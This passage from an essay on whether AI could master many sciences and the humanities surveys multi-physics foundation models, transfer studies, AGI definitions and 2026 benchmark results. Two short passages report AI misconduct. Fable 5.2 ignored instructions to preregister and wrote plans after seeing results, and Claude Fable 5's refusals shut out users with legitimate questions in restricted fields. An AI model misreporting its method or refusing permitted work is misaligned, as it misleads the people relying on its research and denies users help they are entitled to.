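Mundie's full model of human biology is difficult in all these respects. Nobody has a simulator of the human body accurate enough to practise on, and "health" is a much vaguer goal than winning a game. Finding out whether a treatment given at forty prevents a disease at seventy takes thirty years, and each patient provides only one result.

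## Physics models trained on several sciences at once

Most scientific problems have far fewer examples to learn from than the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Polymathic AI, led by the astrophysicist Shirley Ho, is testing whether training a model on other sciences first can make up for this shortage. The project began in October 2023 with support from the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds basic research. The foundation's announcement, *Scientists Begin Building AI for Scientific Discovery Using Tech Behind ChatGPT* (2023), promised a tool for discovery built on the same technology as ChatGPT. Ho usually compares the approach to learning languages. "If you know seven languages, then the eighth is easy to pick up," she told Tompa in *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*.

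Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues that AI has brought science into an "age of fragmented genius", in which each scientific model excels at one thing but is isolated from the others. Language models are broad, but in her view they lack a grasp of the physical world because they learn mostly from text and images. She proposes a "polymathic foundation model" of the natural sciences. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hers would learn from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations as well as text. She defines AGI as the intelligence of a talented undergraduate, who does many things well but not perfectly and learns quickly.

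Ho's "polymathic hypothesis" is that knowledge from other disciplines improves a model's performance on specialised tasks. She describes a way to test for this transfer. Researchers train one model on domain A (pretraining) and then on domain B (fine-tuning), train another on B alone with the same amount of computing, and compare the two on B.

### How one network learns several kinds of physics

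Physicists describe flowing water, sound or hot gas with partial differential equations, which give the rate of change at each point from the values around it. Programs called solvers solve these equations step by step, but a detailed simulation may take months on a supercomputer. A surrogate model is a neural network trained to approximate the solver's results much faster but less accurately. Researchers usually train a new surrogate for each physical system.

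In *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*, McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2023) trained one network on several physical systems at once. The network receives 16 successive snapshots of a system, each a grid of numbers for quantities such as velocity and pressure, and predicts the next snapshot. It doesn't receive the system's equation or constants such as the fluid's viscosity, so it has to infer them from how the snapshots change.

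Different systems have different units and quantities, so the team had to put them into a common format. For each quantity, the software subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Temperatures of 290, 300 and 310 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do pressures of 99,000, 100,000 and 101,000. Each quantity also has its own learned list of numbers, e, and the software adds these lists together at every point in the grid:

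u·e₁ + v·e₂ + p·e₃.

Here u and v are the two components of velocity and p is pressure. A system with no pressure data leaves out the last term. The result always has the same length, so one transformer can process every system, and the software reverses both steps to turn the output back into physical quantities. Training divides the error on each system by the size of the correct values so that the systems with the largest numbers don't dominate.

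The reason to expect transfer is that many equations share terms. The density ψ of smoke in a steady wind follows

∂ψ/∂t = −v ∂ψ/∂x + δ ∂²ψ/∂x².

In the equation, the term with v carries the smoke along at the speed of the wind, and the term with δ spreads it out. McCabe and colleagues pretrained a model on 100,000 simulations with only the first term and 100,000 with only the second, then fine-tuned it on simulations with both. It reached a much lower error with far fewer examples than a model that started from random parameters.

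### Results on fluids

The main experiment used compressible and incompressible flows, shallow water, and substances that react as they spread. Each network in this comparison had the same design and 116 million parameters. An error of 0.01 means the prediction is typically off by about 1% of the size of the true values.

| System | Trained on this system only | Trained on all systems | Trained on all, then fine-tuned |
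|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water | 0.00047 | 0.00240 | 0.00043 |
| Reaction and spreading | 0.0110 | 0.0106 | 0.0087 |
| Compressible flow at the speed of sound | 0.0316 | 0.0281 | 0.0187 |
| Compressible flow at a tenth of that speed | 0.0261 | 0.0172 | 0.0079 |

Without fine-tuning, the shared network beat the specialist models on three of the four systems, but its error on shallow water was five times the specialist's. After fine-tuning, it was the best on all four. Its improvement over the specialist was 70% for the slower compressible flow but only about 9% for shallow water, where the specialist was already very accurate.

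The pretraining data for these networks included the target systems, so the team also ran a stricter test. They removed every compressible flow from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the network on small sets of compressible flows. One set closely resembled the flows left in the pretraining data, and the other was turbulent and almost frictionless. Pretraining helped a lot in both cases. A network pretrained on ordinary video was less accurate than the physics-trained one but still did surprisingly well, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from learning how images change over time and has little to do with physics.

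The benefit of pretraining shrank when McCabe and colleagues moved from two dimensions to three. Pretraining on two-dimensional simulations cut the error by about 12% on one three-dimensional dataset and 4% on another. Their data came mostly from fluids, and they wrote that nobody knew how far from the training data the benefits would extend, or how to measure that distance.

### Bigger collections and newer models

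*The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) describes a more varied collection of data, with 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets. The simulations include sound bouncing around a maze, swimming microscopic particles, exploding stars and the aftermath of colliding neutron stars. Specialists in each subject contributed the simulations, which all use one file format, with regular grids and equal time steps.

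Ohana and colleagues trained four standard network designs separately on each dataset, as baselines for later research. Designs that work with local patterns in the grid did best on nine of the 17 tasks, and designs that break the data into waves did best on the other eight. Some of the gaps were large, and nobody could explain why a given task favoured one design. The team concluded that a single model for everything might be difficult.

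Polymathic AI released its attempt at one, Walrus, in 2025. According to Tompa, Walrus predicts the behaviour of fluids and fluid-like systems, including merging stars, sound waves and colonies of bacteria, and handles long predictions better than earlier models. Tompa also writes that the Well covers "63 different fields of science". This is probably a misunderstanding of "field", which in physics means a quantity with a value at every point, such as pressure. A collection of 16 datasets could hardly cover 63 sciences, though it could easily contain 63 such quantities.

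AION-1 (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) learns from observations instead of simulations. The project and many outside astronomers first assembled a 100-terabyte collection of data, described in *The Multimodal Universe* (Angeloudi, Audenaert and colleagues, 2024). AION-1 uses five sky surveys from that collection, with more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. The data comes in 39 types, including images, brightness measurements and spectra, which record how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. Software turns each type into tokens, and the model is trained to predict an object's hidden tokens from the rest. It learns, for example, what a galaxy's image implies about its spectrum.

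To use AION-1 for a new task, astronomers keep its parameters fixed and train a small network on its output. This method sorted galaxies into ten shapes with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a network trained from scratch on the same 8,000 or so galaxies. With only a few hundred labelled examples, AION-1 was still at least 80% accurate, while the networks trained from scratch fell below 70%. But ZooBot, a specialised model already trained on about 300,000 labelled galaxy images, reached 89.6%.

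Broader training also hurt performance within astronomy, where AION-1 predicted data from its main galaxy survey slightly worse when its training included stars from the Gaia survey. Perhaps the stars took up training time that would otherwise have gone to galaxies. Even so, the result is awkward for the polymathic hypothesis, because galaxies are made of stars and learning about stars might be expected to help with galaxies.

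### When pretraining makes a model worse

Ho writes that small and medium-sized tests have shown that pretraining on biological fluids or ocean simulations helps with aerodynamics and astrophysics. Other groups have had mixed results. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained networks with networks of the same size trained from scratch, using five network designs and eight physical systems. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations and made results 2.3% worse on average. It most often hurt the design from McCabe and colleagues' 2023 paper, doing so on six of the eight systems. Walrus was not among the five designs tested.

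The poor average is due to one combination, in which pretraining nearly tripled the error on a system so easy that typical errors were around 1%. Without that case, the average is a gain of nearly 3%. Chu and colleagues also tested the networks mostly under conditions outside their training data, which is harder than anything in the 2023 table. For waves, the error grew about ninefold when the time between snapshots was shorter or longer than in training. A network that had learned the physics of waves should have been less affected by that change.

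Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, report a more troubling result, because their experiment comes close to the smoke example. The target was Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x².

Farazpay and Bora pretrained a network on four equations other than the target equation. One of the four contains the first term on the target's right-hand side and another contains the second, so the pretraining covered both parts of the target. After fine-tuning on 16 simulations of the target, the network's error was 0.186, compared with 0.094 for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining on related physics was never clearly better than training from scratch, even with a single target simulation. Pretraining on an arbitrary smooth rule with no physics in it made little difference. Farazpay and Bora suspect that the pretrained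 parameters were a bad starting point for learning the new equation. They do not claim that the finding applies to much larger models with more varied training.

By contrast, *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) found that pretraining on simple equations cut the error by 10% to 25% on three more complex problems, one of them a three-dimensional crash simulation. With only 16, 32 or 64 target simulations, pretraining improved next-step prediction by about 30%. Both studies include a test with 16 simulations, so scarcity of data can't explain why one found a benefit and the other found harm. The studies also used different networks and pretraining data, and no one has yet isolated which difference matters.

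Part of the trouble is that all the systems share the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves predictions for one can worsen them for another. *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) argues that physics is more prone to this than language, because physical systems can differ sharply in how fast they change and at what scales. It proposes dividing the network into "experts" and sending each input to only a few of them. But this design does not reliably prevent the problem. *AOT-POT* (2026) reports training MoE-POT, a network of the same general kind, on six datasets and then, from scratch, on twelve. Average error on the original six was 1.57 times as high after training on twelve in the smallest version, and 1.30 times as high in the largest. The harm may therefore be smaller in larger networks, although the test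 does not show that it would disappear.

### Prediction, expertise and discovery

None of these models meets the depth condition. Networks of this kind are faster than the solvers they imitate, but McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they are usually less accurate. A network trained only on a solver's output also has no information it could use to correct the solver's mistakes. AION-1's test on galaxy shapes uses human volunteers' judgements as the correct answers, so a perfect score would only mean that the model matched the volunteers' judgements.

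The project also divides its subjects among several models. Walrus predicts flows, AION-1 analyzes galaxy spectra, and neither can do the other's task. Tompa describes other models for the surface of the sun and for biological molecules. Combining them would give a broad set of tools for the natural sciences, but Ho's proposal does not include the humanities.

A lower error after pretraining means that parameters learned from one system were useful for another. This is not yet a discovery, because physicists have long known that fluids of all kinds obey the same conservation laws, which is partly why Ho chose fluids and astrophysics as starting points. To meet the cross-domain condition, someone would have to extract a new connection from the network and check it. One method Ho suggests is to replace parts of the network with equations that people can read, but nobody has done this for a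 whole transformer.

Her other suggestion is to measure how much each dataset helps with every other and compare the resulting map with the links already in the scientific literature. Two subjects with strong transfer but no shared literature would be worth investigating. The map would take many training runs, since 16 datasets make 240 pairs when the order of training counts. And if Farazpay and Bora are right that a network's starting point can matter more than the relevance of what it learned, strong transfer between two sciences could be an accident of training rather than evidence about nature.

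## General language models measured across many fields

Polymathic AI divides the sciences among several models, but a single general-purpose language model can answer questions about physics, astronomy, biology, law and music. This makes it the closest match to the single machine that the breadth condition requires. Its breadth is fairly easy to test because examiners can give it the same questions they give people, but the results are much harder to interpret.

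### Why one model covers many fields

A model needs some chemistry to predict the next token in a chemistry paper and some law to do the same in a court judgment. The training text contains both, and the training program adjusts one shared set of parameters on all of it. Much of a language model's breadth therefore comes from the breadth of human writing. Writing from different fields already shares a common format, whereas the physics teams had to convert pressures and velocities into one before a single network could learn from all their data.

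Shared parameters also make transfer between subjects possible. Many subjects require arithmetic, reading tables and following long arguments, so training that improves these skills in one subject can improve them in others.

After this stage, developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each attempt with the others:

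A = (r − average of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

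The model can learn to reason without anyone showing it how, because training strengthens whatever habits tend to lead to right answers, including checking its own work. But the method requires problems whose answers can be checked. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these, while an interpretation of Shakespeare has no answer to check against, so a model gets far more of this practice in some of Friedman's subjects than in others.

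### Whether practice in one subject helps with others

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of transfer. They trained a model on a single question, which they call a "polymath sample", and tested it on subjects from mathematics to sociology. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small and had previously been trained only to predict text. In each of 140 rounds, it made 16 attempts at each of 128 copies of the question, or roughly 287,000 attempts in all.

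The most effective question, written by other AI models, combined three sciences. It describes a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs and gives the energy of each hydrogen bond between the strands. The model has to work out how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all the bonds.

| Training | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Average of all subject groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
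| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| None, but one school algebra example in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| About 8,000 mathematics problems | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| 1,389 selected mathematics problems | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| The DNA question alone | 38.3 | 20.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

Training on one question worked better than training on thousands, but it can't have taught the model much biology. Most of the gain in biology appears in the second row, where the untrained model was only shown an example of school algebra. Without the example, the untrained model scored 5.1%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The example and the training mainly got the model to use knowledge it already had. In physics, the example accounts for less than half of the gain, so the model's reasoning probably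 improved somewhat too.

The question's answer key is wrong, which is further evidence that the question taught little science. The fragment has 30 hydrogen bonds, and with the values in the question, breaking them takes 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the correct minimum is three, but the key gives two. The training program therefore rewarded only attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and the model still improved in every group of subjects. Training on another question, about geometry, produced the best biology score, 55.1%, but cut the mathematics score to 15.5%.

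Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maggie Huan and others, which found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than training a model to imitate written solutions. This fits the same explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens problem-solving habits that are useful in many fields, but it adds few facts about any of them.

Evidence about the largest models is less direct, because their developers do not publish the training data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model's predecessor scored 27.6%, and the new model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never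 explicitly trained the model to do. If so, that is impressive transfer for a model trained mostly in other domains.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, raised the record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, an outsider's private collection of puzzle games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having practiced on similar puzzles, though the test cannot show what Anthropic used in training.

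### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid, with performance (depth) on one axis and generality (breadth) on the other. All its authors worked at Google DeepMind.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
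| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo was at narrow Level 4. The ChatGPT of 2023 was at general Level 1, because it wrote short essays and simple programs competently but was not competent at most other tasks.

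The upper levels are demanding because they compare a system with people who have the skill in question. But even at the 99th percentile, a system would be worse than ten of every 1,000 physicists, so only Level 5 meets the depth condition. The general column is more lenient than the breadth condition because it requires this performance only on "most" cognitive tasks, which could mean five of Friedman's nine subjects.

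Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer an alternative with five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they object to the grid because it treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their levels are useful for judging progress towards a polymathic machine, which might surpass everyone in three sciences years before it did so in thirty. Under the grid, such a machine would count as narrow until some unstated point and general afterwards.

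### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology instead. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they adapt Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory groups together human mental abilities whose test results tend to correlate. Mundie's co-author Eric Schmidt is one of the paper's 33 authors.

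The result is a list of ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though both models are now several generations old. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing new memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later.

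*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a strength of this approach. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone tested the machines, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the ones its model is good at. But the definition does not require a model to transfer its skills to new conditions.

The scale also stops far too early to test polymathy, because a machine could score 100% without surpassing the best expert in anything. The mathematics section ends with calculus, so a model that proves open conjectures earns the same 10% as a good undergraduate. Physics, chemistry and biology together make up one fifth of general knowledge, or 2% of the total, with sample questions such as finding the net force on an object moving at constant velocity. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately because they wanted to measure what educated people can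 commonly do, and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people.

### What an average hides

The 57% total and the scores in a typical league table of models are both averages. A system that scores 95 in nine fields and 20 in a tenth would have an unweighted average of 87.5.

| Way of combining the ten scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 87.5 |
| Geometric mean | About 81 |
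| Harmonic mean | About 69 |
| Minimum | 20 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so one low score lowers it more. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and one low score lowers it even more.

Suppose the best human scores 80 in each of the ten fields. The system's arithmetic and geometric means are both above 80, but it fails the breadth condition because it is 60 points behind the best human in one field. Raising its other nine scores to 100 would lift the arithmetic mean to 92, but the system would still fail. The breadth condition depends only on the smallest value of S(f) − H(f), which has to be above zero.

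*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the stricter means to GPT-5's scores on ten abilities. It reports an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about zero. The 16% depends partly on how Fourati handled GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a millionth of full marks. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 39%. The objection to the arithmetic mean still holds, but the 16% is no more exact than the 58%.

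Fourati also considers the minimum score, but finds it impractical for tracking progress because it changes only when the weakest score does. That is a fair objection to using the minimum in a yearly progress report, but it matters less for a condition that a machine either meets or fails. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same logic to its own scale. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its result in each family is its worst from several sets of tests. KataGo's defeats by ring attacks would count heavily under such a rule if the tests included those attacks.

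Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, planning and social understanding, and giving people the same tasks under the same conditions. It reports the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each faculty, without combining the results into a total. This keeps weaknesses visible, and a serious weakness in a single faculty is enough to show that the system lacks the generality of human intelligence.

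This framework would not settle whether a machine is polymathic either. Its comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is unlikely to include the world's best chemist. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the highest human score in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The same problem applies to H(f), which is also a maximum. Burnell and colleagues also leave creativity off the list because it is hard to measure objectively, although it is probably the faculty most relevant to finding connections between fields.

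### GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games

In September 2026, Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's imitation game and concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. For some of the oldest tests, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems, because a more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. This warning also applies to the breadth condition, which a single system has to meet.

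Astra's most striking new result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that start without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for two set-ups using the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

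With reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% in the one that preserved its reasoning. The second score seems fairer to compare with human scores, because people keep their train of thought between moves. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, even though this makes the model's intelligence depend partly on the software around it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, and using a common set-up does make it easier to compare companies' models.

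Astra also learned the games efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, drawn from a pool of about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The result therefore does not show that Astra is more efficient than the best human players. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard its own test as proof of AGI. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data.

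### Exams compared with work

Exams cover many more fields than games do. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by specialists in hundreds of disciplines, according to the directory There's An AI For That. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* gives recent scores on this exam and on several tests of practical work.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
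| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 57.2% | Not given |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | Not given |

Fable 5.2 leads on most of these tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead on business workflows. Differences of a few points mean little, because a model's reported score can vary by source. OpenAI's own figure for Astra on the scientific tasks, for instance, is 64.6%.

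Older exams have become too easy to distinguish between the models. In the score tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, six models from three companies score between 92% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Astra scored only 1.4 points higher on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but on AutomationBench Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%.

Work is harder for a model than exam questions partly because it involves many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 40-step job without a mistake only about 45% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its errors. An exam question also supplies the relevant facts and has a known answer, whereas a professional often has to find out what the problem is. Astra's scores do not show that it is more than twice as good at science as at business, because designers choose how hard to make each test.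 The tables also give no score for the best human, so they cannot show whether any model meets the depth condition.

A model can also score well on an exam but be poor at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Claude Opus 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in July 2026, and no rival mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* scored higher. On another test, its hallucination rate was 50%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it should have said it didn't know.

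Safeguards also affect breadth. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some questions about dangerous subjects. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%, although its overall score hardly changed. The model presumably still had the knowledge, but its refusals made it narrower in practice for users with legitimate questions in the restricted fields.

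Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 several open-ended jobs and described the results in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The model turned a small USB keyboard into a game console on the first attempt, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. When told to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

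In the most relevant task, original research, Fable 5.2 chose a question about company registration, found the data, did the analysis and wrote the paper. It estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not show matching changes, which suggests that the lower fee mostly attracted companies that did little business.

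Mollick rated the first draft above what a second-year doctoral student would produce. It was also 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in reply to every criticism and never cut anything. The instructions called for preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and methods publicly in advance, but the model kept its plans private and wrote some of them after seeing results. Neither Mollick nor anyone else had fully checked the findings. The project shows research ability well beyond answering exam questions, but not better than the best economist's, and one project in a professor's own field is little evidence of ability in other fields. A course on European literature that the model built showed similar lapses of taste.

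### Jaggedness

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", defining AGI as performance at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In Mollick's view, the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors. The 182-page paper is an example, because by human standards a model that can design a natural experiment should also know when to leave something out.

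*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others. It traces the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Users could not easily tell beforehand which tasks AI would help with. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

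Language models perform unevenly across fields partly because their training is uneven. A model gets more examples and more checkable problems in some subjects than in others, and developers put more effort into the skills their customers pay for. Performance also looks uneven because people compare it with their own. Certain abilities usually occur together in people, so someone who can prove a theorem can usually also keep an appointment, but nothing in a language model's training guarantees the same combinations.

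### The general factor in benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks have little in common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68.

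Psychologists have known a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained it by a "general intelligence", or g. The usual method for finding such a factor is principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between the people, or models, who took the tests. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this first component accounts for is

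(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first component would account for 25% of the variance across four unrelated tests and 100% across four perfectly correlated tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores across a large set of AI benchmarks. Every benchmark has a positive weight on this component, so it looks like general capability. This is why Epoch AI can reasonably combine 41 benchmarks into one index. A second, much weaker component pairs high scores on computer tasks with low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

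Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the factor over time. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation among four tests was 0.90, and the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. For models from September 2024 onwards, which include the first trained to reason at length, the average correlation was only 0.43, and the first component accounted for 64%. The newer models may have begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in recalling knowledge. But this last group contained only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the change is not statistically confirmed.

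The number of factors also depends on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study of language models that found a single factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comparing models from different years adds a further complication, because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on almost any test. Two unrelated skills would appear correlated if developers had improved both every year.

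### What the two findings mean for breadth

The general factor is compatible with jaggedness. If three models score 30, 60 and 90 in chemistry and 5, 10 and 15 in history, scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet the best model is excellent at chemistry and terrible at history, with a gap of 75 points between the subjects, compared with 25 for the weakest model. The factor describes which models are better than others, while jaggedness describes how far one model's results differ between tasks, and only jaggedness bears directly on the minimum.

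The factor is more useful for guessing what will happen as models improve. Suppose a future model has a 95% chance of beating the best human in each field. If the results are independent, its chance of winning in all nine of Friedman's subjects is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, and its chance of winning in all of 100 fields is about 0.6%. If instead one underlying ability determines every result, the chance is 95% in both cases.

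Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations that correspond roughly to these extremes. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs all the tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and their scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if improvement in one field carried over well to others.

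The polymath sample fits somewhere between the two. Habits of reasoning seem to spread from subject to subject, but knowledge of a subject has to come from data about it. Models could keep improving in every subject in a contingent world too, as long as someone pays for each improvement. Someone very likely will in programming and medicine, which have large markets. This is much less likely for some of the other subjects on Friedman's lists, since few companies will pay for a machine that understands Mozart better than any musicologist.

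## What superhuman mastery would mean in the humanities

Understanding Mozart better than any musicologist could mean several things. A machine might recall every date, letter and score. It might recover lost evidence, such as what stood on a torn page of a manuscript. It might interpret a scene in *Don Giovanni* in a way that convinces people who have studied the opera all their lives, or it might compose an original opera as good. Recall can be checked against known answers, and recovery often can, but interpretation and original work cannot, so the evidence on AI's ability in those two is harder to judge.

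### Recall of facts

Some history tests simply check facts. HiST-LLM, which *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes, draws on 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies. A harder test covers the examinations by which China chose its officials for over 1,300 years. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about them from 125 reference works. Each question has its own marking scheme, with about 27 criteria on average, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is

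max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available).

An answer that earns 12 of 40 points and loses 2 for an invented fact scores 25%.

None of the 18 models reached 30% on the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning. That figure alone means little, because the marking scheme is so detailed that answers lose marks for anything they leave out. The comparison with about 20 history professors and doctoral students is more informative. The leading models were competitive with them at historical reasoning and at writing an essay as an examination candidate would have. They were far behind historians with reference books at explaining terms and answering factual questions, which is surprising because models are supposed to be good at recall. Letting the models look up documents helped less than telling them to answer as professionals, apparently because the searchable collections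 contain little good material on ancient China. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

The benchmark has an answer key partly because the historians threw out questions that were too contested to mark consistently. Of the remaining 10,891 criteria, 97 required a model to integrate conflicting views. The best model met 23% of these, and most met 12% or fewer.

### Recovery of damaged texts

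Aeneas, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, restores and dates Latin inscriptions and identifies where they came from. Google DeepMind trained it on more than 176,000 inscriptions. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related inscriptions, and retrieves the closest matches. Historians call these matches parallels and have traditionally searched for them by hand.

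Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that for gaps of up to ten characters, Aeneas had the right restoration among its 20 best guesses 73% of the time, and 58% of the time when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas chose the correct Roman province out of 62 for 72% of texts, and its dates were within about 13 years of the ranges historians had given.

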